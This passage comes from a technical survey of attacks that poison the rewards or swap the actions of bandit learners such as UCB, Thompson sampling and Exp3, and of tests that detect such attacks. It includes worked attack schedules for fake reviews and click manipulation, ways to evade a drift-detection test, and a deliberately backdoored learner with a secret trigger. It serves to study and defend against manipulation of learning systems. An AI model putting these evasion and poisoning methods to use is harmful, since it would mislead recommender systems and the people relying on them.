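| Hidden arms | Each reward, but not the arm that produced it | That reward | No | Order $T$ for a fixed rule, unless the means are near 0 or 1 |
| Hidden pulls | The rewards all arms would give, or only their means | Every arm's reward, before the pull | Yes, to time the attack | $K\log T/\mu_\dagger^2$ altered rounds |
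| Fake records during learning | The learner's history | Nothing genuine, but it adds records for any arm | Yes, or a limit on how often the learner returns to an arm | $K\log T$ records |
| Fake records before learning | Genuine records collected so far | The same, but only before the start | Yes | $K\log T$ to $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ records |
| Stored batch | The whole batch | Any reward in it | Yes | No bound beyond the next pull |
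| Swapped arms | Every pull and reward | Which arm produces the reward | Not if it knows the worst arm | $\log T$ swaps, unless the target is the worst arm |

### Rewards without arms

The attack cost below is for an attacker who sees each reward but not which arm produced it. It comes from a calculation, not a published theorem, and applies when rewards are 0 or 1 and the attacker uses one fixed rule throughout.

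Suppose the attacker turns each 1 into a 0 with probability $a$ and each 0 into a 1 with probability $b$. These probabilities can't depend on the arm, because the attacker doesn't know it. An arm with mean $\mu$ then appears to have the mean

$$b + (1-a-b)\,\mu .$$

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) gives the same formula for a harmless case, in which users of a recommender system randomly flip their own feedback to protect their privacy.

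The same linear formula applies to every arm. If $a+b<1$, the arms keep their order and the learner still settles on the best one, but more slowly. If $a+b=1$, all arms look identical to the learner. If $a+b>1$, the order reverses and the learner settles on the worst arm. No fixed rule can make an arm between the best and the worst look best.

Reversing the order is expensive. When the learner pulls an arm with mean $\mu$, the attacker alters the reward with probability

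$$a\mu + b(1-\mu) \;\ge\; (a+b)\min\{\mu,\,1-\mu\},$$

which exceeds $\min\{\mu, 1-\mu\}$ whenever $a+b>1$. The attacker therefore has to alter a fixed share of all rewards, including those of the arm it promotes.

On the news site, where 30% of visitors click on the better article and 20% on the target, the attacker could delete every click and invent one for 10% of the visitors who didn't click. The better article would then appear to have a click rate of 7%, and the target 8%. Because the target would lead by only one percentage point, UCB would still show the better article in about 12% of a million visits, and the attacker would alter about 290,000 rewards. An attacker who sees which article is shown can delete only the better article's clicks, at most about 930 on average.

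The exception is a target whose mean is almost 0 or almost 1. If nobody clicks on the target, the attacker can delete all clicks and let $b$ shrink as the horizon grows. It then alters about $bT$ of the target's rewards and some of the rewards from the roughly $\log T/b^2$ pulls of other arms. The best choice of $b$ gives a total of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, which is sublinear but much larger than $\log T$.

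As with weak attackers, hiding the arms does not protect a deterministic learner whose algorithm the attacker knows, because the attacker can work out every pull from the rewards it has passed on. A learner that knows the flipping rule is safe from lasting harm, because it can undo the formula even when flipping reverses the order of the arms. Gajane and colleagues prove that its regret remains of order $\log T$, multiplied by $1/(1-a-b)^2$, which is 100 in the news-site example.

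### An attack that never looks at the pulls

The attacker of Xu and colleagues can write a separate reward for each arm, but must do so before the learner pulls one and never finds out which arm it pulled. The attack doesn't react to the learner at all. It follows a schedule:

1. For $C_1$ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's reward to 0.
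3. For the rest of the run, it changes nothing.

Setting the target's own rewards to 0 in the first phase keeps the learner trying all the arms, so every other arm collects a long run of zeros. If the attack left the target's rewards unchanged, the learner would quickly abandon the other arms. Those arms would then have few false rewards on record, and the attacker might have to keep adding more. The second phase raises the target's average. In the third phase that average drifts to its true mean, which is high enough because the other arms' averages are near 0 and the learner pulls them too rarely to correct them.

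In this paper UCB has the bonus $\sqrt{\log T/N_i}$. An arm with $n$ rewards of 0 has a score of $\sqrt{\log T/n}$, which falls below $\mu_\dagger$ once $n$ exceeds $\log T/\mu_\dagger^2$. The first phase has to produce that many zeros for each arm, so it lasts about $K\log T/\mu_\dagger^2$ rounds. Xu and colleagues prove that an attack with

$$C_1 + C_2 = O\left(\frac{K\log T}{\mu_\dagger^2}\right)$$

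makes UCB pull the target in all but $O(K\log T/\mu_\dagger^2)$ rounds, with probability at least $1-1/T$. The bound for Thompson sampling has the same order.

Their simulation ran for 50,000 rounds with two arms, one with a mean of 0.9 and the target with a mean of 0.8. The formula gives 17 zeros per arm, or 34 rounds, which matches the $C_1$ they used for UCB and Thompson sampling. Their $C_2$ was 66, and 66 ones after 17 zeros give the target an average of 0.795, close to its true mean. After these 100 rounds the attacker did nothing, and UCB almost never pulled the better arm again. For a million visits to the news site, the same calculation gives about 690 visits in which the attacker deletes any click and about 90 in which it invents one for the target, before any allowance for noise.

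Epsilon-greedy is harder to attack in this way because forced exploration continues after the attack ends. Each forced pull of the better arm then returns an unaltered reward, and the zeros from the first phase have to outweigh all of these rewards. For a constant exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the attacker alters on the order of $\varepsilon T/\mu_\dagger + K$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The paper gives $T^{2/3}$ as a typical exploration rate, which can't be right for a probability. The intended rate is evidently $T^{-1/3}$, which gives the stated $T^{2/3}/\mu_\dagger$ altered rounds. In the simulation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ were both 150.

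To choose $C_1$ and $C_2$, the attacker needs to know the target arm's mean and the learning algorithm. If it doesn't know the mean, it can extend the first phase until it has a reliable lower estimate and use that instead, which keeps the attack cost at the same order. The printed stopping rule is in error because it counts the target arm's pulls, which this attacker can't see. This is easy to repair, since under the protocol the attacker sees the rewards of all arms in every round and can average those.

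An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm might choose long phases, but Xu and colleagues don't analyse this. Their general theorem is weaker than the results for particular algorithms. For every mean-based learner with sublinear clean regret, an attack of this type forces linear regret on some bandit problem while altering $o(T)$ rounds. Exp3 is not mean-based and withstands the attack, because its regret guarantee holds however an attacker sets the rewards before each pull.

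### Fake records among genuine ones

People who post fake reviews can't change genuine feedback, but they can review any product, including one the site hasn't recommended to them. Zeng and colleagues model this in their 2025 paper on fake data. The attacker adds pairs of an arm and a reward, and each reward must lie between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$, such as one and five stars. The learner can't tell these records from real ones, so each one changes the arm's average reward, raises its pull count and advances the round number.

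The basic attack on UCB, Simultaneous Injection, waits until a non-target arm $i$ has $\log T/\delta_0^2$ pulls, where the attacker chooses $\delta_0$. It then adds enough records with the reward $r_{\min}$ to bring the arm's average down to

$$\ell = \hat\mu_\dagger - 2\beta(N_\dagger) - 3\sigma\delta_0 .$$

For every genuine record, this takes

$$\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}$$

fake ones. If the arm's average is 0.8, the threshold $\ell$ is 0.2 and the minimum is 0, the attacker adds three zeros for each genuine reward. UCB then stays away from the arm until after round $T$. The number of fake records per arm is of order $\log T$ for fixed $\delta_0$.

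The theorem requires $r_{\min} < \mu_\dagger - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0$. If all we know about the noise is the range of the rewards, $\sigma$ has to be half that range. For two or more arms and any permitted $\delta$, $3\beta(1)$ is then more than three times the whole range, so no target can satisfy the condition. The attack on bounded rewards has to rely on a weaker condition that Zeng and colleagues also mention, which only requires $r_{\min}$ to be clearly below $\hat\mu_\dagger - 2\beta(N_\dagger)$ when the attacker acts. This can hold once the target has been pulled enough times, provided its mean isn't too low.

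A test of the attack used ratings of ten films converted to rewards of 0 and 1, with $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and the least popular film as the target. UCB picked the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. Nearly all the other pulls came from the waiting period, in which each of the nine other films gets 346 pulls, or 3,114 in total. When the attacker instead added the same fake records at random times, UCB picked the target only 0.02% of the time, presumably because most of the fake records arrived after the best film had built up many genuine ones.

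Against Thompson sampling, the attack reached 99.99% with fewer than 18 fake records on average. This result is weak evidence about bounded feedback, because the formula for the threshold implies that the fake rewards were below about −1.8, while the genuine rewards had means between 0.45 and 0.9 and very little noise.

A site may notice many bad reviews arriving at once. Periodic Bounded Injection therefore splits the fake records into batches of at most $f$ per arm. Between batches, the attacker waits for as long as UCB should avoid the arm, so the attack can satisfy a delay imposed by the site only if that delay is shorter than this wait.

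Small batches leave the attacker little time to wait between them, however. Zeng and colleagues calculate a wait for each batch in the schedule and use the shortest throughout. Suppose a film has 346 pulls and an average of 0.8, and the lower estimate of the target's mean is 0.6. Ten fake zeros lower the film's average only to 0.78, and it takes about 12 such batches to bring it down to 0.6. Around that point the formula for the wait gives a negative number, so the attacker has to add the batches back to back. To keep UCB from pulling the arm during a real pause, the first batch must be large enough to push the arm below the target. In the film test, with batches of ten, this version of the attack also reached 99.68%.

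For an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm, the relevant result is the general theorem for learners that return to an arm at most $B$ times after its average falls behind. Let $U$ be an upper estimate of the arm's mean, $L$ a lower estimate of the target's mean and $N$ the number of genuine pulls so far. The attacker then needs more than

$$\frac{U-L}{L-r_{\min}}\,(N+B)$$

fake records for that arm. It doesn't have to know the algorithm if it has a safe upper limit for $B$. For epsilon-greedy with two arms and an exploration rate of $2/t$, $B$ is about 25 over a million rounds. For UCB, as an earlier section explained, no useful $B$ exists unless the definition also requires a fixed gap between the averages.

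The attack is weaker when visitors rate a film without a recommendation from the learner, because these genuine ratings dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues add the number of such genuine ratings to $B$. If these ratings arrive at a constant rate, the attack may need a number of fake ratings proportional to $T$.

### Fake records before the learner starts

Many sites start a bandit algorithm from old data, which is called a warm start. An attacker may be able to add to that data but lose access once the learner is running. In their October 2026 paper, Zeng and colleagues assume this attacker has read the genuine records and knows the algorithm, the horizon and the permitted range of rewards. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB then picks the target in every round.

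The attacker picks a height $\rho$ above the minimum reward. It gives the target enough records with the maximum reward to keep its average above $r_{\min}+\rho$ until the end of the run, and it gives every other arm enough records with the minimum reward to keep its UCB score from rising above the target's. The lower bound discussed earlier shows that this is the best possible approach, up to constants, when the target's mean is at or very near the minimum. For such a target, the exact leading term of the cost is

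$$\left(\frac{243}{4}\,(K-1)\,\Big(\frac{\sigma T}{R}\Big)^{2}\log T\right)^{1/3},$$

where $R$ is the range of the rewards. Two thirds of the records go to the target because of the way the two costs respond to $\rho$. Raising $\rho$ by 1% adds 1% to the target's records and removes 2% of the others, so the total is lowest when the target has twice as many records as all the other arms together.

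An attacker that does not know the target's mean can need far more fake records. It can estimate the mean only from the genuine old records, so it cautiously uses $\hat\mu_\dagger - 2\beta(N_\dagger)$ or the minimum reward, whichever is higher. On the news site with two articles and $\delta=0.05$, where the target has a 20% click rate, this estimate rises above 0 only after about 930 genuine displays. With fewer, the attacker has to plan for a target that nobody clicks on, which raises the number of fake records from under 800 to about 59,000, as in the earlier example.

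The experiments used the rarely liked film from the earlier example and its nine popular rivals, with only five genuine records per film. In every repetition, UCB picked the target in every round after the start. The formula gives about 124,000 fake records for a million rounds, compared with nearly half a million interventions for Clipped Suppression.

Epsilon-greedy is much cheaper to mislead in this way. Its forced pulls continue whatever the attacker does, but their number is small and known in advance. The number of zeros needed to outweigh them falls as $1/\rho$ and not as $1/\rho^2$, so the attacker splits its records equally between the target and all the other arms together. The total is about

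$$2\sqrt{T(K-1)B},$$

where $B$ limits the forced pulls of each arm. For two arms, a million rounds, an exploration rate of $2/t$ and no genuine old records, this is about 10,000.

Zeng and colleagues also state a general upper bound of order $\sqrt{T\sum_i (N_i+B_i)}$ for attacks on learners that return to each neglected arm $i$ at most $B_i$ times, where $N_i$ is the number of genuine old records. If $B_i$ were of order $\log T$ for UCB, this upper bound would fall far below their own lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$. UCB therefore has no such logarithmic limit when the averages can be arbitrarily close.

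### Poisoning a stored batch

Some systems collect rewards all day and update the learner at night. An attacker with access to the stored data sees the whole batch before changing anything and doesn't have to guess which arms the learner will pull. Liu and Shroff study this case alongside their online attack. Here the attacker knows the algorithm, but for epsilon-greedy it doesn't need to know the exploration rate. It only aims to make the learner pull the target arm in the next round, $T+1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

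Let $\epsilon_t$ be the change to the reward from round $t$, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be arm $i$'s average after the changes. For epsilon-greedy the attacker solves

$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\mu_\dagger \ge \tilde\mu_i + \xi \ \text{ for every } i\neq\dagger,$$

with a small margin $\xi>0$. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For UCB the constraint compares the arms' scores instead of their averages. It is still linear, because the bonuses are fixed once the batch is complete. For Thompson sampling, the constraint limits the sum of the probabilities that each other arm's draw beats the target's. That set of constraints is convex, so the problem remains easy to solve.

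For epsilon-greedy with two arms, the solution is simple. Suppose the better arm has $m_1$ rewards in the batch, the target has $m_\dagger$, and the attacker must close a gap of $D$ between their averages. The attacker lowers each of the better arm's rewards by $Dm_\dagger/(m_1+m_\dagger)$ and raises each of the target's by $Dm_1/(m_1+m_\dagger)$. Nearly all of the change falls on the arm with fewer rewards, usually the target. Online attackers instead mostly change the better arm's rewards, because the target's rewards keep arriving throughout the run.

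Liu and Shroff measured the attack's effort as the ratio of the square root of $\sum\epsilon_t^2$ to the square root of the sum of the squared original rewards. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms, batches of 1,000 rounds and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target arm's mean reward was 0, and the other arms' means were random between 0 and 1. All attacks succeeded, with ratios below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

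The two-arm formula explains the first figure. If the better arm's mean is 0.8 and the target has three of the 1,000 rewards, the ratio is about 5%. Attacking UCB takes even less effort because UCB keeps its arms' scores close together. A neglected arm is always nearly due for another pull, so a small change to the rewards is enough to trigger one. The figure for Thompson sampling is probably a little too low because the paper's version of the algorithm divides each average by $\sigma^2$, which the standard formula doesn't. When $\sigma=0.1$, this makes the arms look 100 times further apart than they should.

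One successful night doesn't give the attacker lasting control. In the same example, epsilon-greedy would pull the target almost all of the next day and collect about 1,000 genuine rewards that average 0. To keep the learner on the target for another day, the attacker would have to close a distance of 0.8 between two arms with about 1,000 rewards each. The effort ratio would rise from 5% to about 70%, even if the attacker could still edit the first day's data. Liu and Shroff do not prove a bound on the effort that repeated attacks require.

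### Swapping the arm instead of the reward

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker who can't change the rewards. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulls and can send a different arm to the environment. On the news site, the visitor would see article B while the learner records that it showed article A. The learner receives a genuine reward but attributes it to the wrong arm. The paper measures the attack by the number of swaps.

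If the attacker knows which arm is worst, it can replace every pull of a non-target arm with a pull of the worst arm. All non-target arms then have the worst arm's reward distribution, so the target looks best unless it is the worst arm itself. These distributions are fixed, so the argument for the oracle attack on rewards applies unchanged. Any learner with logarithmic regret when not attacked settles on the target, and the attacker makes $O(\log T)$ swaps without needing to know the algorithm.

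An attacker who doesn't know the worst arm has to find it during the attack. Liu and Lai's attacker replaces each non-target pull with the arm that has the lowest value of $\hat\mu_i^0 - \beta(N_i^0)$, where both terms refer to the pulls that the environment actually carried out. This is UCB turned upside down, a search for the worst arm that still gives uncertain arms another try. Let $\mu_w$ be the worst arm's mean. The attacker uses a non-worst arm $j$ as a replacement at most

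$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{(\mu_j-\mu_w)^2}\log\frac{\pi^2KT^2}{3\delta}$$

times, so the averages of the non-target arms sink towards $\mu_w$. Unlike the margin in ACE, the distance $\mu_\dagger-\mu_w$ doesn't shrink during the attack. Liu and Lai prove that UCB pulls the target in all but $O(\log T)$ rounds, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The proof covers only UCB, and Liu and Lai, in *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, a shorter version of the paper, leave epsilon-greedy to future work.

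One simulation had ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran for ten million rounds. The attack made UCB pull the target arm in almost every round, although its mean of 0.2 was the second lowest. With $\sigma=0.1$, the theorem limits the number of swaps to about 27,000, or 0.27% of the rounds.

The attack fails if the target is the worst arm. Every replacement reward then comes from an arm at least as good as the target, so the attacker can make another arm look as bad as the target but no worse. It could make the target look better by swapping some of the target's pulls for pulls of a better arm. But a successful attack gives the target nearly $T$ pulls, and $\log T$ swaps hardly change an average over so many rewards. Liu and Lai prove that with $O(\log T)$ swaps, no attack can keep UCB's pulls of the other arms below order $T^\alpha$, for $\alpha<9/(64K)$.

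This theorem is very weak at realistic horizons. For two arms, $T^{9/128}$ is less than 3 after a million rounds and doesn't overtake $\log T$ until about $10^{25}$ rounds. It also doesn't rule out a sublinear cost, and a short calculation shows that one is possible. Suppose that the attacker knows the best arm, whose mean is $g$ above the target's. It replaces every pull of another arm with the target, and it replaces each pull of the target with the best arm with probability $q$. The other arms then appear to have the mean $\mu_\dagger$, while the target appears to have $\mu_\dagger + qg$. The number of swaps against UCB is about

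$$qT + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{(qg)^2}.$$

This expression has the same form as the one for planting records when the target has the minimum reward, and for a fixed $g$ the best $q$ again gives order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. On the news site, where the target is the worse of two articles, the attacker would need about 276,000 swaps in a million visits, or 27.6%. Over $10^{12}$ visits, that share would fall to about 0.35%.

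## Can the learner tell that its rewards are being altered?

A learner can often detect an attack that changes over time. But if an attacker shifts an arm's rewards by the same amount on every pull, no test of the rewards alone can detect the shift.

Without an attack, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, so its average reward converges at a predictable rate. Many of the attacks in earlier sections move the average further than chance would explain, because they begin after a few unaltered rewards or start with a large alteration and then make smaller ones.

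### A test for drifting averages

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, turn this observation into a test. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues of earlier sections.) After every round, the learner takes each arm's average and draws an interval around it, using the same confidence radius $\beta$ that attackers use. It raises an alarm if an arm's intervals from all rounds so far have no point in common. This happens exactly when two of them fail to overlap, that is, when for some rounds $s$ and $t$

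$$|\hat\mu_i(s) - \hat\mu_i(t)| \ge \beta(N_i(s)) + \beta(N_i(t)).$$

If nobody attacks, every interval contains its arm's true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the chance of a false alarm in the whole run is at most $\delta$. The learner needs the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of arms, and it chooses $\delta$. It doesn't need the means or any information about the attacker. The test doesn't affect which arms the learner pulls until an alarm sounds. Wang and colleagues leave open what the learner should do after an alarm, although they mention restarting its estimates.

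An alarm shows only that an average reward has changed. On a real news site, readers lose interest in old articles, which would set off the same alarm without any attacker.

The test works best against an attacker who arrives late. Suppose the better of two articles has been shown 1,000 times before the attack, with a 30% click rate, and the attacker then deletes every click on it. With $\delta = 0.05$ and averages equal to the true means, the alarm sounds after about 1,220 more displays. UCB would show the article about 1,900 more times in a million visits, so the test catches the attack. If the attacker arrives after only 100 displays, the alarm would sound only after more than 11,000 further displays. UCB would show the article only about 900 more times, so the test misses the attack.

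### Which of the earlier attacks does the test catch?

Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB leaves each arm's first reward unaltered and then lowers the arm's average in one step. In the earlier example with a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the better arm's average falls from 1 to −0.72 at its second pull. The test allows a fall of $\beta(1)+\beta(2)$, which is about 0.56, so it detects the attack in that round. A smaller gap wouldn't prevent detection, because while the target has only one pull, the attack's safety margin is more than $2\beta(1)$, which already exceeds the fall the test allows.

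If the learner pulls the target arm first, the attack on epsilon-greedy alters the other arms' rewards from their first pull, so the learner has no genuine rewards from those arms for comparison. But the attack's margin shrinks as the target is pulled more, so a better arm's altered average climbs back towards the target's. When both arms have $n$ pulls, that average has risen by about $2\beta(1)-2\beta(n)$, and the learner detects the change once $3\beta(n)\le\beta(1)$. With ten arms in total, this takes about 17 pulls of each of the two arms.

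Wang and colleagues simulated both attacks with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms over 20,000 rounds, using $\sigma=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 20 repetitions. Across ten bandit problems, they varied the gap between the first arm and the target from $\beta(1)/8$ to $64\beta(1)$. The test detected the attacks with high probability. In attacks on UCB, the alarm came soon after the learner had tried every arm once. In attacks on epsilon-greedy, the alarm times varied more, though most were also early.

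They say that the test also catches the attacks of Liu and Shroff, but they didn't simulate ACE. A calculation without noise, for two arms with a gap of 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, suggests that the outcome depends on the order of the first pulls and on the learner:

- If UCB pulls the better arm before the target, ACE has no target average to compare with and must leave the first reward alone. At the second pull, the better arm's average falls by about 0.78, which sets off the alarm.
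- If UCB pulls the target first, ACE alters the better arm from the start. Its alterations shrink, the arm's average creeps upwards, and the alarm sounds at about the 17th pull.
- If the target comes first and the learner is epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the better arm gets only about six pulls in 100,000 rounds. This is usually too few for an alarm.

The fake-data attack of Zeng and colleagues is easier to detect, because it starts only after an arm has a long genuine record. For example, if one of ten films has 346 genuine ratings that average 0.8, an attacker needs to add 1,038 fake ratings of zero to bring the average down to 0.2. The alarm sounds after about 200 of them.

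Zeng and colleagues suggest that the attacker could look less suspicious by adding the records in small batches or by mixing higher ratings among the zeros. Neither helps against this test, which compares averages regardless of how fast records arrive. The film's average still has to fall as far, so using higher fake ratings only means that the attacker needs more fake records. Their model includes no detection or filtering, and they leave anomaly detection to future work.

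### What can an attacker do without setting off the alarm?

An attacker who knows about the test can limit its alterations to what the test tolerates. Wang and colleagues show that against UCB, the success of such an attack depends on the first reward from the first arm pulled. Let $y$ be this reward as the learner records it, and suppose that the arm is not the target.

If there is no alarm, the arm's average after $n$ pulls is always above $y-\beta(1)-\beta(n)$. After the first few rounds, UCB's bonus for the arm is larger than $\beta(n)$, so the arm's score never falls below $y-\beta(1)$. If this is higher than the target's mean, UCB keeps returning to the arm unless the attacker also raises the target's average, which requires altering a large share of all rewards. Write $x = y-\mu_\dagger-\beta(1)$ and let $C$ be the attack cost. For $x>0$ and no alarm, the number of target pulls is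 at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{3C}{x},\ \frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{x^2},\ \Big(\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}\Big)^{2/5}\right\}$$

with probability at least $1-1/T^3$. In the example with a gap of 1, a first reward of 1 gives $x\approx0.69$. An undetected attacker who wants the target pulled in half of a million rounds must then change rewards by a total of at least 115,000. Zuo's attack, which takes no account of the test, costs 2.4 in the same setting.

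If $y$ is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's mean, an undetected attack can succeed. The attacker treats the arms differently:

1. It leaves the first arm's first reward alone and afterwards holds that arm's average at $y-\beta(1)-\beta(n)$. The average should really be a hair higher, because this value lies exactly on the alarm threshold.
2. At the first pull of any other non-target arm, it subtracts enough to put the reward far below $y$. It then subtracts the same amount at every later pull of that arm.
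3. It never alters the target's rewards.

For a fixed distance $w=\beta(1)-(y-\mu_\dagger)$, the attack cost is of order $\log T$, and UCB pulls the first arm about $9\sigma^2\log T/w^2$ times. The next table shows how quickly the attacker does worse as the gap grows. It assumes two arms, normal noise with $\sigma=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million rounds.

| Gap between the first arm and the target | Chance that the first reward is low enough | Pulls of the first arm if its first reward equals its mean |
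|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 98 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 8,100 |
| 0.4 | 19% | The attack fails |
| 0.5 | 3% | The attack fails |

The same attack works on epsilon-greedy under the same condition on $y$, so an attacker doesn't need to know which of the two algorithms the learner uses. The matching impossibility result for epsilon-greedy is much weaker in practice because its bound on target pulls contains a constant that grows exponentially as $x$ shrinks. In the two-arm setting of the table, with $x=0.1$, this constant is more than $10^{70}$, so the bound is too loose to be informative about any real run.

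In simulations, Wang and colleagues set the first reward either 20% below or 20% above the threshold. Target pulls grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the reward was below the threshold, but the attack failed when it was above. The epsilon-greedy runs are weak evidence about a normal learner. With ten arms, this learner explored at random in each of the first 5,000 of its 10,000 rounds, and afterwards still explored so often that an attacker could influence its choice in only about 1,500 rounds.

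The impossibility results don't protect a learner whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 if it knows nothing more about the noise. Such a learner has to use $\sigma=1/2$, which makes the radius $\beta(1)$ about 1.56 for two arms and $\delta=0.05$. The first reward can exceed the target's mean by at most 1, so the condition $x>0$ never holds on the news site.

### Other algorithms, and a learner with a back door

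Wang and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every learner whose regret guarantee requires only that each arm's recorded average stay close to some fixed value. UCB is one such learner. If the attack doesn't trigger the test, the recorded rewards look like unaltered rewards from arms with slightly different means, and the learner does well on that apparent problem. The attacker therefore has to make the target look best without triggering the test. The theorem rules this out when the first reward is more than $2\beta(1)$ above the target's mean, twice the distance needed for UCB.

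Some randomised learners do not have this protection. Wang and colleagues prove this by constructing one that normally runs UCB but behaves differently when its rewards match certain secret numbers. Each arm has its own set of these numbers. If the first reward equals the opening number for some arm, the learner starts pulling that arm, and it continues as long as the rewards in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on match further secret numbers. After each of these rounds, the learner tosses a coin to choose between the arm and a neighbouring one, and the result determines which number the next checked reward must match. At the first mismatch, the learner switches to UCB permanently.

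Genuine rewards are very unlikely to follow the coin tosses for long, so the learner still pulls each suboptimal arm only on the order of $\log T$ times on average. An attacker who knows the numbers can keep the learner on almost any arm by altering 20 rewards in a million rounds, however large the gap is.

The proof that this attack goes undetected wrongly assumes that the attacker never alters the target's rewards. From round 4 onwards, every reward that has to match a secret number comes from the target. If the secret numbers are far from the target's mean, the average of the target's rewards can drift enough to set off the alarm. Hiding the code in distant decimal places could repair the construction, because the attacker would then change each reward by a negligible amount.

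With this repair, the example proves that knowing the algorithm can determine whether an attacker who must avoid detection succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know the code will almost never activate the trigger, and so in effect faces UCB, with the limits described above. But the example uses a learner designed to be vulnerable and an attack designed for that learner, so it doesn't show that Thompson sampling has such a weakness, or that one undetectable attack works on every learner.

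### A shift that starts with the first pull

The limits on undetected attacks all depend on $y$, the first reward as the learner records it. Wang and colleagues treat $y$ as determined by chance, and their proof for general learners assumes that the attacker does not alter the rewards from first pulls. The attack protocol does not require this, so the attacker can lower the first reward like any other.

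If the attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward of an arm, every average of that arm falls by this amount. The differences between those averages don't change, so the test raises an alarm exactly when it would have without an attack. Wang and colleagues use this fact for the other arms in their own attack, but it applies equally to the first arm. The shifted rewards have exactly the same distribution as those of an unattacked problem in which the arm is worse, so any test that rarely raises false alarms on unattacked problems will rarely detect the shift.

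The constant attack of Jun and colleagues causes no drift in the rewards if it begins in the first round, so an attacker can escape a test for drift without knowing the algorithm. The attacker still has to choose a shift larger than every gap before seeing any rewards. Wang and colleagues stress that their gaps can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed shift is always enough in their setting. On the news site, no gap can exceed 1, and an attacker who deletes every click on the better article from its first display leaves a record of zeros with no drift.

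Zuo's attack on UCB can escape the test for a different reason. It alters an arm's first reward so heavily that UCB may not pull the arm again within a million rounds, and the test needs more than one reward to make a comparison. A reward of −1.44 from an arm with a mean of 1 would look clearly wrong to anyone who knew the arm's usual rewards. To detect this attack or a constant shift, the learner needs information from outside its own record, such as a plausible range for each mean or rewards checked at a trusted source.

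## Do the attacks work on linear, contextual and adversarial bandit algorithms?

An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can also control adversarial bandit learners, which are built for arbitrary rewards, and contextual ones, which use information about each visitor. But the arms of a linear bandit share a parameter, so for some target arms, no attack can succeed with only a small total change to the rewards, even if the attacker knows everything about the learner.

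### Learners built for arbitrary rewards

Adversarial bandit algorithms are designed for rewards that can be any numbers between 0 and 1, set before the first round, rather than drawn from a fixed distribution for each arm. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm that would have earned the most. "Adversarial" refers to this worst-case choice of rewards, not to an attacker who alters them later.

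Exp3 is the best-known example. It gives each arm $i$ a weight $w_i$ and pulls the arm with probability $\pi_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$. After a reward $r$ from arm $i$, it multiplies that arm's weight by

$$\exp\left(-\eta\,\frac{1-r}{\pi_i}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. A reward of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a lower reward shrinks it. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 doesn't see the arm's reward. With a suitable $\eta$, its regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

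In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou attack any learner whose regret is $O(T^\alpha)$ for some $\alpha \in [1/2, 1)$. Before the run, the attacker fixes a template, a rule that gives the false reward for every arm in every round. The template can use the arm's true reward in that round, but not the learner's earlier pulls. Since the learner only sees the reward of the arm it pulls, it behaves exactly as it would if the template rewards were real, so its regret guarantee applies to them. This argument doesn't apply to ACE, because ACE's alterations depend on how often the learner has pulled each arm.

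In the easy case, the target's true reward is at least $\rho > 0$ in every round. The attacker leaves the target's reward unchanged and sets every other reward to 0, as Rangi and colleagues do with stochastic learners. If the learner's regret on the template rewards is at most $MT^\alpha$ for a constant $M$, then by the same argument as for stochastic learners, the expected number of non-target pulls and the expected attack cost are each at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$.

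If the target's reward can be 0, this template may leave all arms tied. The attacker then also raises the target's reward to at least $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$ in round $t$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and $1-\alpha$. Over the whole run, this adds a cost of at most order $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$. The margin between the target and the other arms is never smaller than $T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, so the learner pulls the others at most about

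$$\frac{T^\alpha}{T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}} = T^{1-\epsilon}$$

times. The two costs balance at $\epsilon = (1-\alpha)/2$, where the total is $O(T^{(1+\alpha)/2})$, or $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3. The attacker needs to know $\alpha$, or an upper limit on it, but nothing else about the algorithm.

An attacker who isn't sure which case applies can use the general attack. If the target's reward falls below $\rho$ in only $\tau$ rounds, the attack cost is at most $\tau + MT^\alpha/\rho$ plus a constant. For Exp3 and $\rho = 0.5$, the constant is 16.

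### A lower bound from a slow learner

Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that succeeds on every learner with regret $O(T^\alpha)$ needs total corruption of at least order $T^\alpha$ against some of those learners. Their attack matches this bound in the easy case. In the general case, they leave open whether an attack can succeed with total corruption below order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$.

The proof uses two arms, a better one that always pays 1 and a target that always pays 0.5. The learner is Exp3 with a very small learning rate, $\eta = \beta T^{-\alpha}$ for a constant $\beta$. Its regret is at most

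$$\frac{\log K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta KT}{2} = O(T^\alpha),$$

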